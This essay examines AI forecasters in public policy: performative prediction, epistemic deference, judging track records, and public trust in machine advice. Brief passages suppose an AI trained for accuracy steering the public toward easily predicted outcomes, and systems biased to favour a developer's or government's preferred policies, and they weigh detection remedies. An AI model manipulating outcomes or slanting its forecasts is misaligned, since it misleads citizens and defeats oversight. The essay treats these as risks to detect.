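When many people consult a forecast, it becomes one of the causes of what happens. The sociologist Robert K. Merton described the best-known case in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make the bank fail. A forecast can make a policy fail in the same way. If firms read that a carbon tax will probably be repealed within two years, they may put off buying cleaner machinery. Emissions then stay high, the tax looks useless, and the government repeals it.

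A forecast can also become wrong because people act on it. Suppose an AI forecaster publishes the chance p that a city's hospitals will run out of beds this winter. The higher p is, the more people get vaccinated, so the actual chance becomes 0.60 − 0.5p. If the forecaster publishes 60%, the actual chance falls to 30%.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) shows that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a public forecast can allow for their reaction and still be right. This is possible as long as the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Suppose the forecast is a single probability. If the published forecast is 0%, the actual chance can't be lower, and if it is 100%, the actual chance can't be higher. Because the actual chance changes continuously with the forecast, the two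 must be equal at some forecast from 0% to 100%. In the hospital example they are equal at 40%, because 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.40.

More than one forecast of the same event may prove accurate if published. In Merton's bank example, a published 2% chance of failure might keep depositors calm, so that the chance really is 2%, while a published 90% chance might start a run and make it 90%. Good calibration therefore doesn't show that a widely read forecaster foresaw the failures, because its forecasts may have caused some of them.

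There may also be no single forecast that stays correct once published, if people react abruptly to it. For example, a council might build drainage only if the forecast chance of a flood is above 10%. Suppose the true chance is 15% without drainage and zero with it. Any forecast above 10% leads the council to build, which makes the chance zero, while any other forecast leaves it at 15%, so no single figure can be correct. The forecaster can instead publish both figures, 15% without drainage and zero with it. Both remain correct whatever the council decides, provided that the forecast affects flooding only through that decision. When the public will act on what it reads, forecasts for each choice are therefore safer than one forecast of what will happen.

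In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied what happens when a predictor keeps learning from a world that its own predictions have changed. In the hospital example, a forecaster that publishes 60% sees the chance fall to 30% and publishes that. People relax, the chance rises to 45%, and the next forecasts are 45% and 37.5%. The forecasts eventually settle at 40% because each change in the forecast moves the chance by only half as much. If people reacted so strongly that the chance moved by more than the forecast did, each correction would overshoot further than the last. For squared errors, the paper's general condition for forecasts to settle is likewise that the world reacts less than one for one.

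A forecast that still matches the event's chance after it is published may not earn the best score. If publishing 40% leaves the chance at 40%, the expected Brier score is 0.2400. If the forecaster publishes 42.5% instead, the chance becomes 38.75% and the expected score improves slightly, to 0.2388. The gain is tiny, but it means that honest reporting no longer guarantees the best expected score. That guarantee holds only when the forecaster can't influence the event. A company that trained an AI purely for accuracy could in principle end up with one that nudges the public towards whatever is easiest to predict.

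Successful warnings are the hardest forecasts to judge afterwards. If 100 towns are each warned of a 15% chance of flooding and all build drainage that prevents it, a resident sees 100 warnings, no floods and a large bill. The resident may conclude that the forecaster was alarmist, although about 15 towns would have flooded without the drainage. Comparing these towns with others that ignored the warning can also mislead. The others may have ignored it because they were on higher ground or already had sound drains, and so faced less risk. If they then stayed dry, the forecaster would look worse than it was.

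## How a citizen can judge a forecaster she cannot check

The resident can't check the 55% forecast herself. She would need traffic data, statistical training and several free weeks to rebuild it, and she has to vote long before 2028. The second premise of the argument for deferring is that she has good grounds to believe the forecaster is more accurate than she is. Those grounds have to come from outside the forecast, such as from the forecaster's record or the opinion of people who have tested it.

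### Reasons to trust someone else's reasons

Patients often can't check what their doctors tell them, and philosophers worked on this problem long before AI forecasters existed. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) describes a lay person who has not done the research behind an expert's claim and could not do it. She can't judge the merits of that research and may not understand it. He argues that she can still believe the claim rationally if she has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons for it. If she relied only on her own reasoning, her beliefs would be cruder and less reliable. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues got a given number in it.

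Hardwig adds that a chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. It is unclear whether a program meets this condition, and philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can be an expert. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that it can have genuine expertise. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that it could deserve trust without being an expert. The citizen can leave that dispute open. People have good reasons to believe a thermometer, which isn't an expert, because they have evidence that it is reliable.

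Hardwig doubts that lay people can get much evidence of this kind on their own. A patient might expose an obvious quack by asking the right questions, but she would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm that her doctor is incompetent. She can ask other doctors, but then she depends on them instead.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful. He lists five kinds of evidence that could help a lay person choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that using any of these well takes expertise. For AI forecasters, his objection is stronger for some kinds of evidence than for others.

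### Arguments and published reasoning

Suppose a transport consultant thinks the charge will fail, and the resident reads his explanation alongside the AI's. According to Goldman, much of what experts say to support their views is *esoteric*, meaning that a lay person can't tell whether it is true. She can check the rest, which he calls *exoteric*. She can also see how each side handles objections, and if one answers them all and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. But Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a poor sign of knowledge because skilled debaters produce them too.

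A language model's quick, smooth replies are almost no evidence that it forecasts well, because it replies that way on any subject and would do so just as well for the opposite conclusion.

Its explanation may also have little to do with how it arrived at the figure. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the reasoning a model displayed did not reflect how it reached its answer. Users often see only a summary of that reasoning, sometimes written by a smaller model. The paper therefore argues, without an experiment of its own, that people should be discouraged from asking models for reasons at all. That advice goes too far for forecasts. If the explanation for the 55% relies on a tram line that the council has already cancelled, the resident can spot the mistake without knowing anything about traffic models, though she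 would learn much less from finding no mistake.

She can also test the forecaster without reading its reasons. In a fresh conversation, she could ask for the chance that traffic will *not* fall by a tenth. If the answer is 60%, that and the earlier 55% can't both be right, because they add up to 115%. Or she could lower the charge in her question from £10 to £1 and see whether the forecast changes. These tests are quick and can expose a careless system, but a badly calibrated one can pass them. For example, a system that answered 50% to every question would pass the first test, because its two answers would add up to 100%.

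### Agreement and credentials

Agreement from other experts is good evidence only if they might have disagreed. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 40% of the time when it is false. A citizen who thought the claim was 50% likely to be true should go up to 67% when she hears his endorsement. If a second, equally reliable expert reaches the same view independently, she should go up to 80%. But if the second expert believes whatever the first one does, the citizen should stay at 67%.

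Goldman shows that the same holds for an imperfect follower. Someone who repeats the first expert's view only 70% of the time still adds no evidence if he is equally likely to repeat it whether it is true or false. His agreement counts only if he had some chance of catching the first expert's mistake.

An AI forecaster that agrees with the experts may be a follower of this kind. In *Who Endorsed It?* (2026), researchers told language models that someone had endorsed an answer. The models moved towards that answer, and moved further the more expert the endorser was supposed to be. They did this even when the answer was wrong, and became more confident in the errors that more expert endorsers had led them into. So if an AI's searches turn up a famous professor's opinion of the congestion charge, its agreement with the professor gives the resident little evidence that the forecast is right.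 Agreement between two AI forecasters is weak evidence too, since they often learn from the same sources.

Goldman treats a degree as another form of agreement, because the examiners certify that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider basic. The closest equivalent for an AI forecaster is a high place in a public ranking. Rankings are useful when an outside body runs them, but a developer's own comparisons deserve more suspicion. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had outperformed doctors, which found that only a tiny fraction of the studies had a design that could support the claim.

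The resident then has to decide whose rankings to believe. Levy thinks people decide by extending the trust they already have. Someone who trusts a newspaper will trust the benchmark it quotes, and someone who trusts a rival outlet will trust a rival benchmark. People with bad sources decide the same way as people with good ones, and they can't tell from their own perspective which kind they have.

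### Track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a lay person can get for judging an expert, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anyone can check later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer repeatedly predicts eclipses correctly, a lay person can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the astronomer knows something others don't.

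Levy objects that experts often dispute what counts as a success. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Economists and epidemiologists disagree about the harms and benefits of the COVID-19 lockdowns, so lay people can't use the outcome to decide which of them to trust.

His objection is much stronger for causal forecasts than for event forecasts. Anyone can check whether a bill passed by June, just as anyone can see an eclipse, so a long record of accurate forecasts on such questions is good evidence even for someone who knows nothing about politics. A layperson has more trouble telling whether a policy worked, as with whether the brake pads needed replacing. The resident can therefore have much better grounds for trusting an AI's forecast of whether the council will adopt the charge than its forecast of what the charge would do.

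**Who chose the questions.** A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.20 on 100 hard questions can improve it to 0.10 by adding 100 questions with obvious answers. A company can also test many systems and advertise the luckiest. If 20 systems answer ten yes/no questions by tossing coins, there is a 68% chance that at least one gets eight or more right. A record is much better evidence if someone other than the forecaster picked the questions, published them in advance and counted every answer.

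A citizen should check whether the questions in a forecaster's record resemble the policy she is judging. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that people should normally defer to an AI system with a well-established advantage over them, but should hold back on questions outside the domain where it has been validated. A good overall score can hide poor performance in one domain. Suppose a system has a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.10 on 450 questions about politics and finance and 0.30 on 50 about local transport. Its overall score is 0.12, but on transport it did worse than if it had answered 50% every time. A resident judging a local traffic policy should therefore look for a record on traffic in cities like hers, over about two years.

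People can also use "this question is outside its domain" as an excuse to dismiss a forecast they dislike. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander describes asking two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His own movement had put its money and energy into getting such a treaty, and he decided that the question was probably one that AI forecasters are bad at. He may be right, given forecasters' poor record on AI, but he admits it looks bad that he rejected them the first time they challenged his worldview. A citizen can guard against this by deciding whether a question is within the forecaster's domain before she sees the answer.

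**A citizen can ask whether a forecaster's record belongs to the system now in use.** A developer can replace an AI forecaster's model, instructions and search tools without changing its name. Goldman says lay people can place some trust in those trained by a proven expert, because the expert has probably passed on her methods. A new version of a good system deserves some trust for a similar reason, and newer models have also tended to forecast better than older ones.

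An upgrade can still make particular forecasts worse. The system described earlier turns 60% into 55% to correct for its model's past errors. If a new model's 60% is already accurate, the same correction will make it less accurate. Upgrades also limit what a citizen can learn from the record of long-range forecasts. By the time anyone can score a system's ten-year forecasts, its developer will almost certainly have replaced it with one that has no ten-year record.

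### Testing a forecaster on rare harms

Track records are weakest as evidence about forecasts of unlikely disasters, where a wrong forecast can do the most harm. In the earlier example, drainage was worth building if the chance of a flood was above 10%. A forecast of 5% when the true chance was 15% would wrongly lead the council not to build it.

Suppose the forecaster has given a 5% chance to each of 20 independent harms, and residents decide to reject it if three or more occur. If it is calibrated, one harm should occur on average, and the chance of three or more is

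1 − P(none) − P(one) − P(two) = 1 − 0.358 − 0.377 − 0.189 = 0.076.

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 independent harms a 5% chance, and citizens reject the forecaster if three or more occur. They would wrongly reject a good forecaster about 8% of the time. If each harm really has a 15% chance, the chance of three or more is 1 − 0.039 − 0.137 − 0.229 = 0.595, where the subtracted numbers are the chances of zero, one and two harms. Citizens would therefore catch a forecaster that understates the danger threefold only about 60% of the time. With a higher threshold, they would reject fewer good forecasters but miss more bad ones, and a lower threshold would have the opposite effect.

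| Reject the forecaster if at least this many harms occur | Chance of rejecting a calibrated one | Chance of catching one whose true rate is 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 96% |
| 2 | 26% | 82% |
| 3 | 8% | 60% |
| 4 | 2% | 35% |

A pass is therefore only modest evidence that the forecaster is calibrated. If a resident initially thought the two kinds of forecaster were equally likely, a pass under the three-harm rule should raise her confidence from 50% to 70%.

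Residents could judge a forecaster much better with more events. If they checked forecasts of 100 independent harms and rejected the forecaster when nine or more occurred, they would wrongly reject a calibrated forecaster 6% of the time and catch the bad one 97% of the time. But harms are often not independent. If the 20 forecasts concern houses in the same valley, one storm could flood them all. In the extreme case, where either all 20 flood or none does, residents using the three-harm rule would catch the bad forecaster only 15% of the time. Bad forecasts of rarer harms are even harder to catch. If a forecaster gives each of 20 independent harms a 1% chance and the true figure is 3%, residents who reject it when two or more occur would catch it only 12% of the time.

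### Probabilities and costly policies

For some dangers, nobody can collect even 20 comparable cases. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base costly policies on probabilities for such dangers. They discuss only the risk that AI will cause human extinction, but their argument begins with general claims about what makes a probability fit for governments to use.

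Their first premise is that a government owes people a justification when it restricts their freedom, especially if the policy burdens some more than others. It shouldn't base such a policy on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and a probability given without evidence doesn't justify the policy either. If somebody announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, the public would ask for the evidence.

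They then argue that a forecaster can use only three kinds of estimate to try to convince a sceptic. An *inductive* estimate comes from similar past events, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. A *deductive* estimate comes from a theory or model that people have reason to trust. A *subjective* estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, which she asks others to accept because of her record.

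Narayanan and Kapoor argue that induction, theory and a forecaster's record all fail to support forecasts of extinction by AI. No past event is similar enough for induction. Scientists can use physics to estimate the danger from asteroids, partly by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts to large ones, but no comparable theory exists for AI. A good record doesn't help either, because skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting something so different.

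They add that an overall score would hardly reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. In their example, two forecasters always know the true probability, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, the better one would need on the order of a trillion questions to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score.

That figure is so large because it comes from overall scores, which rare events barely affect. Checking low-probability forecasts separately works much better. If a forecaster gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts are probably too high, since a calibrated forecaster would see that result only 5% of the time. Citizens should therefore ask to see a forecaster's low-probability forecasts on their own. This test doesn't work for forecasts of extinction, because there aren't 300 comparable events to check.

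The argument is weaker against ordinary policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't aim it at them. They call measuring forecasters' skill invaluable in geopolitics, and they accept forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects. A forecast about a congestion charge can be based on what happened in cities that have tried one. Someone still has to choose which cities count as similar, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that such choices come down to intuition. They quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but a forecaster could treat an exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, and each comparison might suggest a different probability. The strength of a forecast's basis is a matter of degree, and their argument doesn't establish how weak it must be before a government should ignore the forecast.

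A reader who commented on the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the danger, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor say that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. Their reason for treating the two sides differently is that those who want to restrict people's freedom should bear the burden of proof. This is plausible when doing nothing leaves everyone as they were, but less so when doing nothing lets some people's houses flood.

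Another reply is that a government is still forecasting when it refuses to give a number. A council that turns down the drainage is acting as if the chance of a flood were below 10%, and residents can't dispute a figure it never states. But this doesn't make a badly founded number any better, even if the council's unstated one may be badly founded too.

A citizen can sometimes judge a policy without knowing which forecaster is right, because every plausible forecast would lead to the same decision. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A measure that would remove the danger entirely is worth the money on both estimates if it costs less than 0.38% of the loss it would prevent, and on neither if it costs more than 3%. The choice depends on which group is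 right only if the cost falls between those figures. This method requires putting a finite value on the loss. If people treat extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, and they prefer policies that would do some good even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

### Who gains from the answer

Hardwig accepts that a lay person can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer. Such suspicions matter more to her than to the expert's colleagues, who can test his arguments themselves. In a study Goldman cites, published reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time when nonprofits sponsored them, but only 5% of the time when drug companies did. Companies may pay mainly for studies of drugs they expect to do well, which could explain some of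 the gap, but a reader who knew only the sponsor would still be right to discount the companies' reports.

A citizen can consider what the developer stands to gain. A company that sells forecasts has a strong incentive to be accurate on questions its customers can check, but its incentives are less reassuring on questions they can't. Alexander notes that customers react strongly to any sign of partisan bias in technology, so developers try to appear neutral. They could do so by moving forecasts on divisive policies towards 50%, which would make the forecasts less accurate. Developers also have a direct stake in some policies. If an AI company's model forecasts that an AI safety law would destroy thousands of jobs, a citizen should discount the forecast as she would a drug company's report on its own drug.

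A government could order developers to bias their systems, as Alexander fears, but it might not need to. A developer that hopes for a public contract or fears a new regulation has a reason to make its system's forecasts more favourable to a minister's preferred policy.

A client who pays for a forecast can mislead the public without altering the AI. In the earlier example, five runs of the system put the charge's chance of working at between 50% and 90%, and a group campaigning for it could publish only the 90%. Opponents of the charge could ask whether traffic would fall by 30% instead of 10%, and publish the low probability they got. Both figures would be genuine forecasts, and the forecaster's public record would show nothing wrong.

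Levy warns that accusations of bias seldom settle a dispute, because both sides make them. Climate sceptics with industry funding, for example, say that climate scientists are chasing grants. A citizen can put the question to an AI forecaster herself, in her own words, for a few pounds, which she can't do with a human expert. She can then swap the names of the parties and see whether the answer changes. These checks expose a client's selective quotation quite well, but are less good at exposing bias in the model. The model could favour one kind of policy whichever party proposes it, as some models do on economic questions.

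### Comparing the remedies

Suppose a developer's system is honest on every question that will resolve within a year, but adds ten percentage points to the probability it gives that the government's policies will succeed in the long run. The most common proposals for keeping AI forecasters honest would have trouble detecting this bias.

*Public scoring* would not reveal the bias for years, because forecasts can be scored only after their questions resolve. Meanwhile, the system's excellent score would make people more likely to believe its biased forecasts.

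An *independent audit* has a better chance. With enough access, auditors could confirm which model the public is using, read its hidden instructions and ask it thousands of paired questions that differ only in who proposed the policy. If the model gave higher forecasts when the government was the proposer, the auditors would still have to show that this was bias and not a sound judgement that the government proposes better policies. They also can't know in advance whether a forecast for 2035 is right, and their findings apply only to the version they tested. The public also has to trust the auditors, which is harder if the developer pays them.

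In the markets that Alexander proposes, where AI forecasters bet against one another, a biased system would lose money to the others. Because AI labour is cheap, such markets could cover far more questions than today's, including ones the public suggests. They would work less well on distant questions. If savings earn 4% a year, £1 paid in 14 years is worth only 58p today, so even a trader certain of an outcome would pay no more than 58p for a bet that returns £1 then, unless the market paid interest on the stakes. A market would also fail to correct an error that all the traders shared.

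Prediction markets have particular trouble with causal questions. Bettors need a rule for deciding who won, and Alexander points out that no such rule can express what a policy would cause. Some bettors also exploit gaps between the rule's wording and its obvious meaning. Alexander suggests asking an AI forecaster the causal question directly, since it isn't trying to win anyone's money. The citizen then gets an answer to the question she cares about, but loses the test that made the market price worth trusting.

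*Published reasoning* would be the least likely to expose the ten points, because a fluent model can explain 65% as convincingly as 55%. It is more useful to a specialist, who might notice that the system had left out the cities where similar charges failed. Most residents would then have to take the specialist's word for it. According to Levy, they will do so only if the specialist belongs to an institution they already trust. An audit that includes specialists from rival political camps could therefore persuade people who would not be swayed by a better score.

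## What makes people follow or ignore a forecast or warning

A forecaster's record on similar questions is usually the best guide to how much citizens should rely on it. Their actual reliance can also depend on whether the forecaster is a machine, whether they have seen it make a mistake, and whether they like its answer. For decades, psychologists have studied how people respond to machine advice, at first from simple statistical formulas and more recently from language models.

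### Aversion to algorithms and preference for them

Statistical formulas predicted better than people long before language models existed. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) cite a review of 136 studies of health and behaviour in which formulas did about 10% better than human forecasters on average. They wanted to know why people still so often choose the human forecaster.

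In their first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers at a business school. They predicted how well real students had done on an MBA course from details such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made predictions from the same details. The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 students next to the true results, another made its own predictions and then saw the results, a third did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether a bonus of up to $10 would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

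In five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, with about 2,400 participants, people who had seen a model make forecasts had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a human, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than they did. In one experiment the human alternative was another participant, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain the result. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

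Some loss of confidence is reasonable. Someone who expected the model to be nearly perfect learns something when it makes a mistake, and if she has seen only the model's errors, she may not realise that people make bigger ones. The people who saw both sets of errors didn't have that excuse. A citizen will usually see more of the AI's errors than of people's, because AI forecasters publish scores and hardly any politicians or columnists do. She may hear that an AI got an election wrong without hearing how her favourite columnist did on the same race.

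This result is compatible with the finding by Biswas and colleagues that people revise their opinion of an AI system's accuracy only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Dietvorst and colleagues compared reactions to a model with reactions to a person, not with Bayes' rule, so people could react too weakly to mistakes by either and still react more strongly to the model's.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They gave people numerical advice, told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people, and used the weight of advice described earlier to measure how far each person moved towards it. Across tasks such as guessing a person's weight from a photograph and forecasting which songs would be popular, lay people moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Other researchers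 they asked to predict the result expected the reverse.

Differences between the two sets of experiments explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues' participants mostly had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst and colleagues found that aversion to the model grew after people had seen it perform. The preference for algorithms also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

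Whether people follow a computer's advice also depends on the subject. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. In other studies they cite, people imagining themselves as patients followed a doctor's advice to have an operation more often than a computer's. If citizens treat policy the same way, they might make a sensible distinction, accepting an AI's figure for the chance of a flood but resisting its opinion on whether to build the drainage.

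Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016) reports that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Small adjustments need not reduce accuracy much. If a model correctly forecasts a 55% chance that traffic will fall by a tenth and a resident lowers it to 50%, her expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0025. If she rejects the forecast and keeps her own estimate of 25%, it worsens by 0.09.

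### Judging advice and acting on it

A more recent meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, offers another way to reconcile the findings. People showed no significant preference for AI or human writing when they only had to evaluate it, but they generally preferred a human's recommendation when deciding whether to follow it. For example, they rated health plans from an AI as highly as plans from a human, but were more willing to adopt the human's.

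A voter is partly a bystander and partly a decision-maker. She acts when she votes, but her vote is unlikely to decide anything, and many policies will hardly affect her. She is mostly a bystander when she reads a forecast about farm subsidies, but becomes a decision-maker when she reads that her street will probably flood and has to decide whether to sell her house. The meta-analysis suggests that she will then want to hear the forecast from a person. An experiment in which people rate AI policy forecasts could therefore overstate how much those forecasts would influence people who have something to lose.

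The preference for human advice was also weaker when the decision felt distant, for instance because it had little to do with the person making it. The association's advice to firms extends this to planning for the future. That is worrying because AI forecasters' track records come from events a few months away. If people more readily accept an AI forecast about pensions in 2060 than one about next year's bus fares, they will be most receptive where there is least evidence of accuracy. The meta-analysis covered consumer advice and did not test this with policy forecasts.

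### Advice about public policy

*People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice in addressing societal and personal challenges* (Böhm, Jörling and colleagues, 2023) studied a situation closer to the citizen's. Its four experiments showed 3,308 Americans advice on social or personal problems and varied what they were told about its author. People who knew that an AI had written the advice thought its author less competent, but they did not think worse of the advice itself and were no less willing to share or follow it. However, they only had to say whether they would follow advice about a social problem, not act on it, so this does not contradict the meta-analysis on people who have to act.

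*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect on opinion. In July 2024, 1,601 Americans each rated their support for one of four policies on a scale from 0 to 100: research into geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), imports of cheaper medicines, pay for college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for what users post. Each person then read a message in favour of the policy, written by GPT-4o, and rated their support again. Some messages were labelled as the work of an expert AI model, some as the work of a human policy expert, and the rest had no label.

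Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The labels made no significant difference, although 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label believed it. The AI label reduced this increase by 1.04 points compared with the human label, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2.89-point reduction to a 0.80-point gain. A penalty for AI authorship is therefore possible, but it is unlikely to be more than about 30% of the total effect. The difference between the AI label and no label, which is how most human writing appears, was close to zero. Older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

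Several features of the experiment probably made the messages seem more persuasive than they would be in a campaign. The researchers chose policies on which few people had firm views and asked for the second rating immediately after the message. Every group read a persuasive message, so some of the 9.74 points could come from people giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The messages were also one-sided advocacy, whereas a forecast of a 55% chance of success also implies a 45% chance of failure.

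The weak effect of labels is a problem for the argument about good grounds. A citizen who can't check a claim herself has to judge where it came from, and to do that she needs at least a label naming the source. If readers change their views by the same amount whoever wrote the message, they are probably responding to its content.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested that explanation on belief in conspiracy theories. In the study, 2,193 Americans, nearly all of whom endorsed a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, talked to a language model or, in some groups, read a single message from it. Most of the models tried to talk people out of the theory, and the researchers changed one feature of the exchange at a time. The conversations worked about as well when people knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange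 as a debate, and when the AI's replies were half as long. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument.

Unlike policy forecasts, conspiracy theories often have strong evidence against them that believers haven't seen. Still, the result suggests that a "55%" forecast alone will persuade fewer people than a page of facts about other cities' charges. Similarly, in AP-NORC's *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 American adults, 71% said an explanation of how information was gathered was extremely or very important when deciding whether to consider it factual. This is a reasonable standard for news reports but a poor one for AI forecasts, because a bad figure can come with a convincing explanation.

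### What people say they want from AI

CleanTechnica's *Study Suggests People Trust AI More That Government And Social Media* reports on a 2026 survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation that studies how the public can shape AI. Almost 40% of respondents said an AI system would weigh their interests more fairly than a person would in a decision affecting daily life, while about 31% chose a person. The figures appear to come from the ninth round of the project's Global Dialogues, because CleanTechnica reports them alongside a finding that the project published from that round.

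That round had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Two thirds were under 35, and most lived in cities and spent a lot of time online. The project warns that the results don't represent any country's population. A nine-point lead for AI in a sample that size is probably too large to be luck, but a sample with more pensioners and fewer people who do paid tasks online could easily reverse it.

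The participants were much more willing to let AI inform their community's decisions than make them. Asked how they would like their community to make decisions, 49.7% wanted an AI that helped them understand the issues while they decided, 8.4% wanted another person to decide for them, and 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them. Even when told to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never decide the rules that everyone lives under. One of the most common reasons was that people, unlike the AI, have to live with the decision.

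The project reports that 77.2% of respondents thought they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI gave them a personal report explaining what the decision would mean for their household. Such a report would consist largely of causal forecasts, so people want these forecasts even though there is little evidence that AI systems can make them reliably.

The same organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of participants trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. This figure partly reflects how little they trusted their representatives. It also does not measure how far people would shift their views towards a particular forecast, which would need to be tested in experiments.

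### How far a recommendation moves a belief

Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, recorded the beliefs of 377 Americans before and after an AI's recommendation, collecting 60,252 pairs in total. (The "DGP", or data-generating process, is whatever produces the recommendations.) In each of 160 rounds, participants looked at a photograph of a face and used a slider to give the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw the AI's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answer. They were paid according to their accuracy, under a rule that rewarded them for reporting what they believed. About half the participants had information about the AI's accuracy, and the rest had none.

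On average, people's beliefs moved 7 percentage points towards the AI's recommendation. People who were almost sure of one answer moved more than anyone else when the AI contradicted them, but hardly at all when it agreed. People who already gave at least a 62% chance that the person was over 21 did not move, on average, when the AI said "Over 21".

Bayes' rule gives a different pattern. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time for both age groups, its errors are unrelated to the participant's own, and it says "Over 21". A participant who had put the chance that the person was over 21 at 50% should move to 80%, one at 62% should move to 87%, and one at 5% should move only to 17%. People in the middle should move the most, and agreement should make people more confident. Kovach and colleagues' participants behaved more as if their answer only had to match the recommendation, so those who already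 thought the person was probably over 21 had nothing to change.

Individual participants varied a lot around these averages. Only 46.7% passed the researchers' test for having a point beyond which agreement no longer moved them, though nearly all moved further when the recommendation contradicted them more strongly.

If people respond to policy advice in the same way, it matters whether a forecast is given in words or as a number. A resident who already thinks the charge has a 65% chance of working would learn nothing from a chatbot that told her it would "probably work". If the chatbot said 90% or 55% instead, she could see whether it was more or less confident than she was. But Kovach and colleagues tested only verbal recommendations about faces, and their participants had no reason to want a stranger to be over 21.

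### Forecasts people do not want to hear

Scott Alexander set aside forecasts of 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, and he had a reason to want a particular answer. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that he had an "uh oh" moment on seeing the first number but has not lost hope. He justified this by saying that AI experts, including people in his own movement, had forecast AI's progress better than superforecasters had.

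It is a real reason, but it doesn't justify ignoring the forecasts completely. Suppose he had thought the treaty 20% likely, and saw a 50% chance that AI forecasters are worthless on such questions. If they are worthless, he should stay at 20%, and if they are reliable, he should go to about 2%. Weighting the two equally gives 11%. To stay at 20%, he would have to be certain that the forecasts told him nothing. The treaty depends on diplomacy between two governments as well as on AI progress, and his movement's good record covers only AI progress.

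He could have accepted the forecasts and kept campaigning. A 2% chance of a treaty might justify a lot of effort if the treaty would prevent a large enough harm, and a forecast of whether the treaty will happen doesn't show how much the campaign adds to that chance. People often treat a low probability of success as an attack on the cause, so they reject a forecast that need not change what they do.

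One man's account can't show how common such behaviour is, but Alexander was better placed than most people to avoid it. He writes about forecasting, thinks AI forecasters are about as good as the best humans, and noticed what he was doing. In AP-NORC's poll, 21% of Americans said that agreeing with information was very or extremely important to considering it factual, the lowest share for any of the four factors listed. People may underestimate how much agreement matters to them, as Alexander might have before he asked about the treaty.

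Party loyalty can change people's opinion of AI as a whole. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans, while the overall figure had barely changed. AI systems improved greatly in those two years, but their reliability can't have risen for Republicans and fallen for Democrats, so something else, perhaps the parties' changing relations with AI companies, must explain most of the swing.

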